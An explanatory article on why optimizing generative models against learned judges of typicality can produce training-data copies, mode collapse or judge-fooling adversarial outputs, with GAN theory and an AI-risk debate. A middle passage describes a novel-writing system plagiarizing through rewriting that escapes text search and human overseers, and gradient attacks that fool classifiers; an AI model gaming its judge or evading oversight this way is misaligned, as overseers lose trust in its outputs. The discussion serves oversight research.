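# How optimizing toward a learned judge of typicality pushes outputs toward copying

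## Generators, judges and what counts as a copy

A generative model learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or web pages, and then produces new items of the same kind. Developers often train or steer one with a second learned function that scores how much an item resembles the real examples or text familiar to people. That second function is a judge of typicality, and the model whose outputs it scores is the generator.

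A generator under enough pressure to look typical could end up reproducing its training data, because the most typical items may be the ones already there. Some generators do this, others repeat a few outputs that nobody ever wrote or photographed, and many do neither. The two failures need separate names because they cause different harms. A copied photograph can infringe a copyright or violate a patient's privacy, while a chatbot that tells every user the same new story is just much less useful.

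### The generator and its judges

A generator turns random numbers into outputs. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, writes it as a function $G(z)$, where $z$ is a draw of random noise. Each draw produces an output, and the frequencies of the outputs over many draws are the generator's probability distribution. Language models generate text word by word. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a random draw picks one.

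In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the judge is a network called the discriminator. Each training step gives it a batch of real images labelled 1 and a batch of generated images labelled 0, and it learns to output the probability that an image is real. With ideal training, that output depends only on how common the image is among real data compared with generated data. The generator learns from the gradient of this score. Because the discriminator is differentiable, the training algorithm can calculate which small change to each pixel would raise the score, and from that how to change the generator's parameters. Goodfellow points out that the generator's loss function doesn't refer directly to the training data, so the generator gets all its information about the data through the discriminator. The discriminator also keeps learning, so what the generator is optimizing toward keeps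 changing. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the ideal, unrestricted game reaches equilibrium when the generated distribution equals the real one and the discriminator outputs one half.

Another kind of judge is a density model, which models the data directly by assigning a probability to every possible output (or a probability density, if the data are continuous). Training raises the probability of each training example, and because the total must stay at one, this lowers the probability of the rest. A language model that has only been pretrained is a density model. It calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The same network can be both judge and generator, since its probabilities can be used to score text or to write it.

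Many image generators are diffusion models, which use a denoiser to produce images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Training mixes a random amount of noise into a clean image and adjusts the network to predict that noise, which amounts to estimating the clean image. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times, removing a little noise each time. The denoiser therefore supplies a direction in which to change the image, unlike the other judges, which supply a number. An ideal denoiser would point toward the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise.

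A preference model learns from pairs of answers in which people, or another AI model, have marked the better one. Training adjusts the preference model to score that answer higher. It measures typicality only indirectly, to the extent that raters favour familiar answers. Because text consists of discrete words, its score can't be passed back as a gradient that shifts one word slightly toward another, so developers use reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored well. The training objective usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is a fixed copy of the language model from before this stage.

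### Sampling, matching and maximizing

Suppose that 60% of the letters in an archive open with "Dear", 30% with "Hello" and 10% with "Hi". Sampling from this distribution means drawing openings at those rates. Matching it means adjusting another generator until it produces openings at the same rates. Maximizing probability means always using the most probable opening, so every letter begins with "Dear". Even with a perfectly accurate judge, maximizing loses the archive's mix of openings.

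Matching needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data distribution $p$ and the generator's distribution $q$ is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, and its value generally changes when they are swapped. The forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, is large when the data contain something that the generator almost never produces. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, is large when the generator often produces something that the data almost never contain.

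Take a collection of cat pictures with 49.5% tabbies, 49.5% calicos and 1% unrecognizable smudges, and two bad generators (natural logarithms, lower is better):

| Generator | Tabby | Calico | Smudge | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all tabbies | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Even three-way split | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL is lower for the generator that covers both kinds of cat, although a third of its pictures are smudges, while reverse KL is lower for the one that rarely produces calicos. Textbooks therefore call forward KL "mass covering" and reverse KL "mode seeking", a mode being a peak of the distribution. But this contrast depends on the generator being unable to fit the target closely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that a flexible enough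 generator can match the target closely under either direction.

The same paper shows why preference training belongs partly under matching. The standard objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the generator, $R(y)$ the score of answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. It looks like plain maximizing. Its exact solution, though, is a whole distribution, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$, and training moves the generator toward that target. How much the distinction matters depends on $\beta$. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and whose scores differ by one point. At $\beta=1$ the better answer ends up about 2.7 times as frequent as the other. At $\beta=0.1$ it ends up about 22,000 times as frequent, and matching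 has become maximizing for practical purposes.

The distribution developers want also differs from the one they have. Nobody can write down the distribution of all cat photographs. Developers have a training set of $m$ examples, and the empirical distribution puts probability $1/m$ on each. Goodfellow notes that maximizing the likelihood of the training set is exactly equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence from the empirical distribution to the model. Taken literally, this objective is best met by a generator that reproduces the training set. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, illustrate this with a simple density model that places a small bell curve on every training point. As the curves narrow, the likelihood of the training data grows without limit and the samples shrink onto the training points. The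 classical remedy is to choose the width by the likelihood of held-out data, but this method can't be used with a GAN, which provides no likelihoods.

### Four outcomes

A model can store an example without ever producing it. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a legal essay, treats memorization as a fact about the model and regurgitation as the event in which the model generates an exact or nearly exact copy. The four outcomes here all concern outputs.

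Requiring a copy to be identical to a training example suits text but is poorly suited to large photographs, where one changed pixel would mean the image no longer counts as a copy. Nasr and colleagues therefore set a threshold on the root-mean-square pixel difference between two images, on a scale from 0 to 1. One output of the image generator Stable Diffusion differed by 0.031 from a training photograph of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, and the two look the same.

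A fixed threshold also flags images that aren't copies. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SolidMark*, generated 5,000 small images and inspected the ten closest to the training set under an adjusted version of this distance. Most were blurry and nearly one colour. Plain images lie close to other plain images, whether real or generated. A better definition of a near-copy is an output that matches one particular training example more closely than independent new data would. Meehan and colleagues test for this by checking whether a generated item or a fresh real one lies farther from its nearest training example. If the generator matches the data, each is farther half the time. If the generated item is usually closer, the generator is copying.

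Averages can hide copying, however. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, construct a generator that recites a training point 40% of the time and otherwise produces poor outputs far from the data, and the far ones cancel out the near ones. They look at each training example $x$ separately. An output counts as a copy of $x$ if it falls in some ball $B$ around $x$ such that

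$$q(B)\ge\lambda\,p(B)\quad\text{and}\quad p(B)\le\gamma$$

where $p$ is the real distribution, $q$ the generator's, and the user picks $\lambda>1$ and a small $\gamma$. In words, the generator hits the neighbourhood of $x$ at least $\lambda$ times as often as reality does, and the neighbourhood is small.

In mode collapse, a generator covers only a few of the acceptable kinds of output. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cat generator that over-represents orange tabbies and misses calicos. Each tabby it generates may still be new. According to Goodfellow, GANs rarely collapse onto a single output, but they often collapse partially, for instance by producing many different views of the same dog.

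The remaining outcome is an output that the judge wrongly rates as typical, though it resembles nothing. A judge is a neural network trained on a limited set of inputs, and such networks can give extremely confident answers on inputs that a person or an optimizer has constructed to produce them. A generator can in principle get a high "real cat" score with a texture in which no person would see a cat.

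### Hard cases

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) searched ten terabytes of web text for strings of at least 50 characters from chatbot answers. Some of the exact matches were distinctive, such as "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a handful of pages. Others were phrases that thousands of people have written, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". The researchers call the line between common language and problematic copying "fuzzy and subjective".

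The comparative definition helps separate copying from stock phrasing, because a stranger writing independently could easily produce a stock phrase. A test in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), by Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, also helps. They trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they compared the next-word accuracy of models that had trained on it with that of models that had not. The gap was 65 percentage points for one news announcement in capital letters, and under 4 for a templated report on stock options that had many near-duplicates in the data. Leaving out one source of a stock phrase changes almost nothing in a model's predictions, so the phrase is not a copy of that source. A chatbot that puts the phrase in every letter has lost variety, which is a different fault from copying.

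A portrait of a known person in a new pose is not a near-copy. Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got an easily recognizable one, at a distance above 0.3 from each of the four nearest training images. They do not count it as memorized, though they add that new pictures of real people can still harm privacy. Kriplani and colleagues distinguish pixel-level memorization, where nearly the whole image matches, from reconstructive memorization, where a particular person or object reappears in a different image. The Obama portrait is at most reconstructive memorization, though they concede that neither type has a precise mathematical definition.

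Pixel distance is a weak basis for that verdict, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit that their definition would miss a training image passed through a colour filter, because the filtered image is far from the original in pixel space, yet anyone who saw the two side by side would call it a copy. Unlike the Obama portrait, the filtered image takes its whole composition from one source. The hardest case is a person with a single photograph in the training set. An image of that person in a new pose would be far from the photograph by any pixel measure, but the model could not have drawn the face without it. The leave-one-out test would count this image as a copy and the distance test would not. Which test should take precedence depends on whether the concern is a copied picture or an exposed person.

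Last, imagine a model that only ever tells one original joke. The joke is in no training set, so this is mode collapse without copying, but it would still count as a copy under a careless setting of the definition above. Suppose there are 10,000 training jokes and some way to measure distance between jokes. The smallest ball that is centered on the nearest training joke and contains the new one will typically hold about one in 10,000 of all real jokes. The generator puts all its probability in that ball. At $\lambda=20$ and $\gamma=1/1{,}000$ the original joke therefore counts as copied, and only a much smaller $\gamma$ prevents this.

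### Novelty and variety come apart

A model that reproduces its whole training set evenly is the opposite of the joke teller, because its outputs are varied but none are new. Alaa and colleagues observe that such a model achieves perfect fidelity and diversity without generating anything new, and Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, found that it beats a trained GAN on two common quality scores. A casual viewer probably wouldn't notice the copying, since 100 images drawn from a model that reproduces 50,000 will include no repeats about nine times in ten. Meehan and colleagues give an example of the converse, in which a model loses variety without copying. If the data are an equal mixture of two bell curves and the generator models only one of them, but does so perfectly, it over-represents that half and copies nothing. Both failures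 can also occur together, as when a model repeats a single training example.

Losing variety is sometimes the more tolerable fault. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) argues that a generator with good, new, but repetitive outputs is useful once the user removes the duplicates. That holds if enough distinct outputs remain, but removing the joke teller's duplicates leaves only one joke.

Real systems fall between these extremes. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) examined a diffusion model that generated brain scans close to real ones in fidelity, but only 38% of the real scans had a generated scan in their neighbourhood. Coverage that low could come from copying a few patients' scans or from generating new scans within a narrow range, and *M3-Score* measures memorization separately.

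## What maximizing a typicality score finds

A designer may reward typicality to keep a machine away from strange solutions. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a machine that learns what a screwdriver is from scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then has to make one. They want a fairly average screwdriver, but if tiny ones are cheaper and still count as screwdrivers, a machine that minimizes cost will make tiny ones. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often set the rest to extreme values.

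The result depends on the rule the machine learns. The simplest rule that separates the two sets of scans may well accept the tiny screwdriver, since nothing in the data requires the rule to depend on size. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. A machine with that rule might report that it can't make any screwdriver, because it can't duplicate a scanned one to the precision of the scan. Taylor and colleagues want a "conservative" concept that avoids both extremes, though they aren't sure that such concepts form a natural kind.

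Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, explained the same idea with two examples in *Conservative concept boundary*, on the website Arbital. In the first, a questioner learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to some category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits and is simple, but it also includes −1 and $9^{999}$. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" adds nothing new. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is still simple and much more cautious. In the second example, a machine learns from five burritos and five other things, and then has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The designers could include a burrito poisoned with botulinum among the negative examples, but the simplest rule might then exclude botulinum and still allow ricin. A conservative rule would take its limits from the five good burritos, none of which contains any poison.

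Commenters on that page asked whether this was just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. One of them wrote the loss out, roughly as

$$L=100(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{FP}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{FN}+\lambda\,C$$

where FP and FN are the rates of false positives and false negatives, $C$ measures the rule's complexity and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reply was that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about. That seems right, because the penalty acts only on mistakes that the training set contains. If no training burrito contains ricin, multiplying the penalty by 100 does nothing about ricin.

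Taylor and colleagues review existing methods and doubt that any would learn a conservative concept. Training a classifier and then building whatever object it most confidently classifies as a screwdriver would lead to objects unlike anything in the training set, which therefore lacks the negative examples needed to rule them out. Adding odd objects with correct labels helps only partly, because people find them hard to label and the retrained network will misclassify other objects. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, would by default also learn a simple separation with odd cases at its edge.

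Adversarial training between a generator and a discriminator has almost the opposite problem. The discriminator may be able to detect differences that the generator can't remove. If the generator can't match the exact shades of paint on the training screwdrivers, the discriminator can classify everything it makes as fake, no matter how good the handle and blade are.

Human overseers can miss differences that matter. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has learned to write from a corpus of human novels. It could plagiarize one of them with a simple rewriting scheme that defeats a text search, although anyone who compared the two books would notice. Even an overseer much more intelligent than the system can miss the plagiarism, because copying a book is easier than finding its source. Arbital's *Informed oversight* makes the general point that a judge has to give the same score to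 two outputs it can't tell apart.

If plagiarized and original work score equally, nothing deters plagiarism, and the generator will tend to produce whichever is easier to learn. Rare but severe punishment could restore the deterrent in principle. If the overseer catches one plagiarized novel in 1,000 and deducts 1,000 points, the average penalty is one point per plagiarized novel. But the system learns this only from experience, and it would need roughly 1,000 plagiarized novels to estimate the average to within a point. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested having the system submit a report with each story, listing the works it drew on, and rewarding the report for being informative even when that lowers the story's score. Taylor and colleagues like the idea but point out that nobody knows what form of report would also expose offences that the designers haven't thought of.

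### The argument by premises

The screwdriver machine treats typicality as a limit and optimizes something else, namely cost. A GAN's generator optimizes the typicality score itself. That difference matters, because an optimizer working within a limit tends to end up at its edge, while an optimizer of the score climbs to its peak. The argument that it will find copies there has four premises:

1. The judge learns from finitely many examples.
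2. Its score peaks at or near those examples.
3. The generator can reach the peaks.
4. Nothing else in the objective rewards distance from the examples.

If all four conditions hold, enough optimization produces near-copies of training examples. A generator that maximizes the score may produce the same training example every time, while one that matches a distribution with a peak at every example will reproduce them all.

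Every real judge learns from finitely many examples, but this alone is weak evidence that maximizing its score leads to copying. A straight line fitted to 1,000 points, for example, need not pass through any of them. The premise would be false in practice if the judge received a stream of fresh data and never saw the same example twice, because no example would then have any special influence. It also doesn't quite fit a preference model, because training pushes the better answer's score above its rival's, not above every other answer's.

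Whether the generator can reach the peaks depends on the medium. A language model can output any string, including an exact copy of any training document. An image generator with few parameters may be unable to reproduce 50,000 photographs, and the screwdriver machine lacks the paint it would need to make copies. A GAN's generator is further limited because it can find the training images only through the discriminator.

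The easiest premise for designers to make false is that nothing else rewards distance from the training examples. They can subtract points for closeness to a known training example, or add a task that no stored example solves, such as designing a screwdriver for a new kind of screw. The KL penalty in preference training instead rewards closeness to a reference model, so it discourages copying only to the extent that the reference model rarely copies.

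That leaves the claim that the score peaks at the examples. Most of the argument rests on it, and it is often false.

### Where the peaks lie

The simple density model with a bell curve on every training example shows when it is true. Take three examples, at 0, 1 and 5, and curves of width $h$, and let the score of any number $x$ be the average height of the curves:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

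| Width $h$ | Peaks of the score | Examples at a peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 1 and 5 | all three |
| 1 | 0.5 and 5.0 | only 5 |
| 3 | 1.47 | none |

With a width of 0.1, the judge has in effect memorized its training set. The score at 0.5, halfway between two examples, is less than 1/130,000 of the score at either one, and an optimizer that starts nearby will end on an example. With a width of 3, the curves merge into one hill that peaks near 1.5. A generator that maximizes this score outputs 1.47 every time, which eliminates variety but doesn't copy any training example.

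In the middle row, where the width is 1, the neighbours 0 and 1 have merged into a single peak at 0.5, which matches neither example, while the isolated example at 5 still has its own peak. The peak at 0.5 is about 1.8 times as high, so a thorough optimizer ends up there. An optimizer produces a copy only if it starts near 5 and climbs to the nearest peak. Copying therefore depends on how wide the judge's smoothing is compared with the gaps between examples, and the same width can be narrow for an unusual example and wide for common ones.

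Narrow peaks are also hard to find, so the judge that best satisfies the premise about peaks can have the peaks that are hardest to reach. At $x=3$ and a width of 0.1, the score is below $10^{-86}$, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, so a generator that starts there has no slope to follow. Taking the logarithm of the score restores the slope at most points.

The example of bell curves on a line shows that learning from finitely many training examples is not enough to put the score's peaks on them. The judge also has to fit them very tightly, as a discriminator does when it has memorized its training set. The bell curves are a poor model of a neural network trained on photographs, and nobody can read a network's equivalent of their width off its parameters.

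### The likeliest output is not a typical one

Even if the judge's score is the true probability of each output, the highest-scoring output may not resemble anything in the data.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about $1.4\times10^{28}$ of those mixed sequences, and together they account for 8% of all runs, while 100 heads in a row turns up about once in $1.5\times10^{22}$ runs. The most probable sequence is therefore a very misleading example of what this coin does.

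Continuous data behave the same way. A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, in 1,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of one in each has its highest density at the centre. According to the documentation of the statistical software Stan, the squared distance of a random draw from the centre follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. Its mean here is 1,000, so draws lie about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$ units from the centre, and almost all fall between 29 and 34. The density at the centre is about $10^{217}$ times that at a typical draw, but the region near the centre is so small that samples almost never land there.

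In information theory, an output $x$ is typical of a distribution $p$ if $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average over samples, the entropy. In high dimensions, nearly every sample meets this condition, but the most likely output usually doesn't because its probability is too high. Density is therefore a poor typicality score to optimize. It correctly gives low scores to outputs that are too improbable, but it gives its highest scores to outputs that are more probable than real samples usually are.

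The same thing happens in real generators. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) studied what a diffusion model's highest-density images look like. Ordinary sampling adds a little randomness at each denoising step. They stopped adding it partway through, which moves the image toward a region of higher density. On a model of small photographs, they compared the results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample was as likely as its high-density counterpart.

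The high-density images were poor photographs. When the researchers switched off the randomness early in the process, they got nearly blank images. Switching it off midway gave something like cartoon drawings, though the training sets contained no cartoons, and switching it off late gave blurry pictures. The researchers also blurred test photographs of faces, which always raised the likelihood in proportion to the strength of the blur. Simple images, such as a blank wall, are easy to predict, and across 1,344 images the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with how little information each image contained, as measured by compressed file size.

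This is good evidence that the image to which a diffusion model assigns the highest density need not be a stored photograph. It isn't conclusive, because the method finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data, and the search could have missed a higher peak at a training image. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) found the same effect in a model that calculates likelihoods exactly instead of approximating them as diffusion models do. That model also gave very high scores to sketches and other images that its training data barely covered.

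*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported that using a language model to search for the most probable continuation of a text gave dull prose that often fell into a loop. Each repetition of a sentence makes the next one easier to predict, so the loop keeps gaining probability although no person would write it. The paper proposed drawing each word at random from the few most likely instead. In 2020, Hugh Zhang and colleagues reported that people's ratings of generated text rise with its likelihood up to a point and then fall, a pattern they called "the likelihood trap". The models were small by today's standards, but the coin example suggests why the pattern doesn't depend on a model being bad. A looping paragraph repeats itself, but it is usually not a copy of any document.

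### Images that satisfy only the judge

A classifier's score can lead even further from the examples. Suppose cats measure between 4 and 6 on some scale and other animals between 0 and 2. The usual statistical classifier puts the boundary near 3, and its score keeps rising as the measurement increases past that point. Something that measures 1,000 therefore gets a higher "cat" score than any cat. Training only required the classifier to separate the two groups, which it can do without lowering the score beyond 6.

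An image can be changed in thousands of directions, and an optimizer can compute which one raises the score. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains how an attacker can use the gradient to adjust a photograph's pixels until a network misclassifies it. The change can be too slight for a person to notice and still make the network assign a nonsensical label with complete confidence. The same search, started from noise instead of a photograph, can find the meaningless textures that score as cats.

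The essay discusses two explanations that bear on what an optimizer will find. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on fine patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. In their experiment, a network trained only on manipulated images, with labels that looked wrong to people, still did well on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues pointed to geometry. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. After a million examples, it made no errors in 10 million random tests, yet its boundary still crossed the spheres in places. An optimizer can go straight to these places, even though random sampling almost never hits them.

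Adversarial training, which adds such manipulated images to the training set with their correct labels, closes part of the gap. Madry and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way and then had to make visible changes to fool it, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4. Gaziv and colleagues did the same with photographs and found that the manipulated images also changed what people reported seeing. The changes measured up to 30 on a scale where two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130.

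In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would always keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful enough optimizer could find, while Christiano guessed that larger networks, more data and adversarial training would probably get rid of them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a clue in Christiano's favour. That is right for small changes to real photographs, but a generator that builds an image from nothing isn't limited to small changes, and robustness near real photographs is little evidence of how the score behaves far from them.

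A GAN has a defence that a fixed classifier lacks, but only while its discriminator keeps learning. If the generator drifts toward outputs that measure 1,000, those outputs appear in the next training batch labelled as fake, and the discriminator learns to score them lower.

### The faciest possible face

This came up in an argument over what image generators imply about AI risk. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI would be catastrophic. One worry behind that argument was that a machine might learn human values but miss some crucial part. Grace replied that image generators produce faces with nostrils even though nobody programs them to, so learned models may capture complicated things without leaving out the important parts.

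Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that one should ask such a system for the "faciest possible thing" and see whether the result looks human. The LessWrong discussion that followed was mainly about what this request means.

One critic took maximizing typicality to mean finding the most probable output. The critic tested this with StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN that turns Gaussian noise into faces. Given a vector of zeros, the point where the noise has the highest probability density, it produced a normal-looking person. The experiment is easy to repeat, but the densest noise doesn't necessarily produce the densest image, because a generator stretches some regions of the noise and compresses others.

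A defender of Soares answered that the most probable face was irrelevant. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest on whatever function measures quality, not the most probable one, which the defender said is a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length. That function has to remain accurate when an optimizer searches for its highest score. A face generator doesn't have to meet this requirement, because it draws samples and doesn't maximize anything. Modelling ordinary faces is therefore much easier than building a judge of faces that remains accurate under optimization.

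Another critic agreed that scoring isn't sampling but drew the opposite lesson. DeepDream, a 2015 program that filled pictures with hallucinated animals, maximized a classifier's score alone, which works badly. Current systems use a method called guidance, which combines a generator, which models what images are like, with a judge that steers it. The equivalent for essays is to sample from the distribution of good essays, which doesn't require finding the highest-scoring essay conceivable. The critic thought planning could work the same way, with developers improving the generator and the judge together.

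The defender conceded that staying near ordinary outputs keeps the images realistic, but objected that it sacrifices quality for typicality. With faces, little quality is lost, since a good face is an ordinary face. The defender proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then steering it with a face classifier, and predicted that the faces would probably come out nightmarish or not at all. An AI that may only make plans resembling past plans has the same problem when the best plan is unlike any of them. The critic replied that people can plan strange futures, and that a model could learn to do so by retraining on its own results.

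Each side was right about the procedure it had in mind, but a face generator's normal faces do little to show that its judge would stay reliable if someone searched for the image it scores highest. Grace's original point still holds, because it concerned what a model can learn, not how its score behaves when maximized. The defender expected a monster and the critic got an ordinary person, but what matters for the copying argument is that neither expected the faciest face to be a photograph from the training set.

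Taylor proposed a procedure between sampling and maximizing, called a "quantilizer", which ranks the possible outputs of a trusted source by how well they do the task and picks at random from the top 1%. No output can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If that source produces a near-copy once in 100,000 outputs, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000, however highly the judge scores copies. A maximizer has no such bound. The quantilizer has the drawback that the defender of Soares named. Taylor and colleagues say it is difficult to find a source that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% is also likely to solve the task.

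## Copying and collapse in generative adversarial networks

GANs are a more direct test of the copying argument than the screwdriver machine, because a GAN's generator is trained only to get a high score from the judge. Most of the experiments date from 2014 to 2022, when GANs were among the leading image generators. Diffusion models have since replaced them for most image generation, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the mathematics still applies wherever developers train a model against a discriminator.

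### One training round

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Each round starts with the discriminator. The program draws $m$ training images $x_i$ and $m$ noise vectors $z_i$, turns the noise into images $G(z_i)$, and adjusts the discriminator $D$ to raise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\log D(x_i)+\log\big(1-D(G(z_i))\big)\right]$$

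The first term is high when real images score near one, and the second is high when generated images score near zero. The program then draws new noise, holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. In the original experiments, each network took one step per round. Training the discriminator to completion each round would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset it would also make the discriminator overfit, learning the particular training images instead of what real images have in common.

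Early generated images are so poor that they score near zero, where $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat and the generator learns little. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximize $\log D$ instead, which makes the gradient about 1,000 times as large for an image that scores 0.001.

### What the best generator would produce

Let $p$ be the real distribution and $q$ the generator's. With unlimited samples, the discriminator's objective becomes

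$$V=\int \left[p(x)\log D(x)+q(x)\log(1-D(x))\right]dx$$

An unrestricted discriminator can take any value at each image independently of the others, so it is enough to maximize $a\log y+b\log(1-y)$ for a single image, with $a=p(x)$ and $b=q(x)$. The derivative, $a/y-b/(1-y)$, is zero at $y=a/(a+b)$. The optimal discriminator is therefore

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

An image that is three times as common among real data as among generated data scores 0.75. Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $V=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)$, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of $p$ and of $q$ from their even mixture. This divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same, so the generator does best against an ideal discriminator by matching the real distribution.

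In practice, the training images stand in for the real distribution, so the same proof applies with the empirical distribution in place of $p$. The best generator is then one that produces each training image with equal probability. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that, for Gaussian data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the true distribution and any finite sample from it is $\log 2$, the largest possible value. A generator that has learned the true distribution perfectly therefore gets the worst possible score when measured against the training set.

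However, gradients may not lead there. An ideal discriminator would score every training image one and every generated image zero. Its score would then be flat around the generated images, the same problem as with the very narrow bell curves, and *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) points out that further updates of the generator can become impossible.

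A smoother discriminator does provide a slope. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, analysed a simplified GAN that has one. It has no generator network, and training adjusts the generated density directly. They proved that training on $n$ examples eventually converges to the empirical distribution, but that it can pass close to the true distribution on the way. Their bound on the distance from the truth after training for a time $t$ has the form

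$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{t}}+\frac{B\,t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first term shrinks as the model learns, and the second grows as it fits chance features of the sample. The best stopping time grows as $n^{1/3}$, and the bound at that time shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$, so 64 times as much data halves the guaranteed error. A model that has memorized its data gains far less from more examples. If pictures vary in all 12,288 of the numbers that make up a 64-by-64 colour image, halving that model's error takes roughly $2^{12{,}288}$ times as much data.

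### Why training usually stops short

In this simplified model, training ends in copying unless someone stops it first. Real GANs have further obstacles to copying. One is that the generator has only indirect access to the data, which Goodfellow and colleagues considered a possible advantage.

Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow argued in *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs* (2018) that memorizing training images can be harder than generating realistic new ones. A generator that has fully memorized its data must turn almost every possible noise vector into some training image, including vectors never drawn during training. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, guaranteeing this takes a number of training noise vectors at least proportional to the number of training images. For realistic new images, they argue, a constant number can be enough. A copier has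 to divide the noise into separate regions, one or more for each training image, whereas an ordinary generator can let its output change gradually from one noise vector to the next.

In one experiment on a dataset of seven points, researchers fixed a set of noise vectors in advance, trained the generator until it mapped all of them onto the points, and then gave it fresh noise. When the fixed set was small, the fresh outputs formed a single blob that covered all the points. With a larger set they formed a ring, and with about 50,000 vectors they landed on the seven points. The researchers extrapolated that memorizing 50,000 images would take about 100 million noise vectors.

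That extrapolation is rough, and the theorem limits what anyone can guarantee about memorizing the whole training set, not what a given network will do. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues trained a GAN for 100,000 steps with batches of 64, which gives its generator at most 6.4 million noise vectors. Its outputs were still measurably closer to the training images than new photographs were, so partial copying evidently starts long before complete memorization.

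### A GAN built to copy

*On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a contest on the data-science site Kaggle in which entrants deliberately removed these obstacles. Each of the 924 teams had to generate 10,000 small pictures of dogs, and was given 20,579 dog photographs and nine hours on one graphics processor per submission. The five best teams won $2,000 each under a scoring rule that penalized copying.

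Some entrants built what the organizers call a memorization GAN, which works in two stages:

1. The program trains the discriminator on real training images only and shows it nothing from the generator. The discriminator becomes a test of whether an image belongs to the training set.
2. The program freezes the discriminator and trains the generator to score well with it. The generator gets no random noise. Its input is a "one-hot" vector, a list of zeros with a single one in it, and each position of the one comes to stand for one training image.

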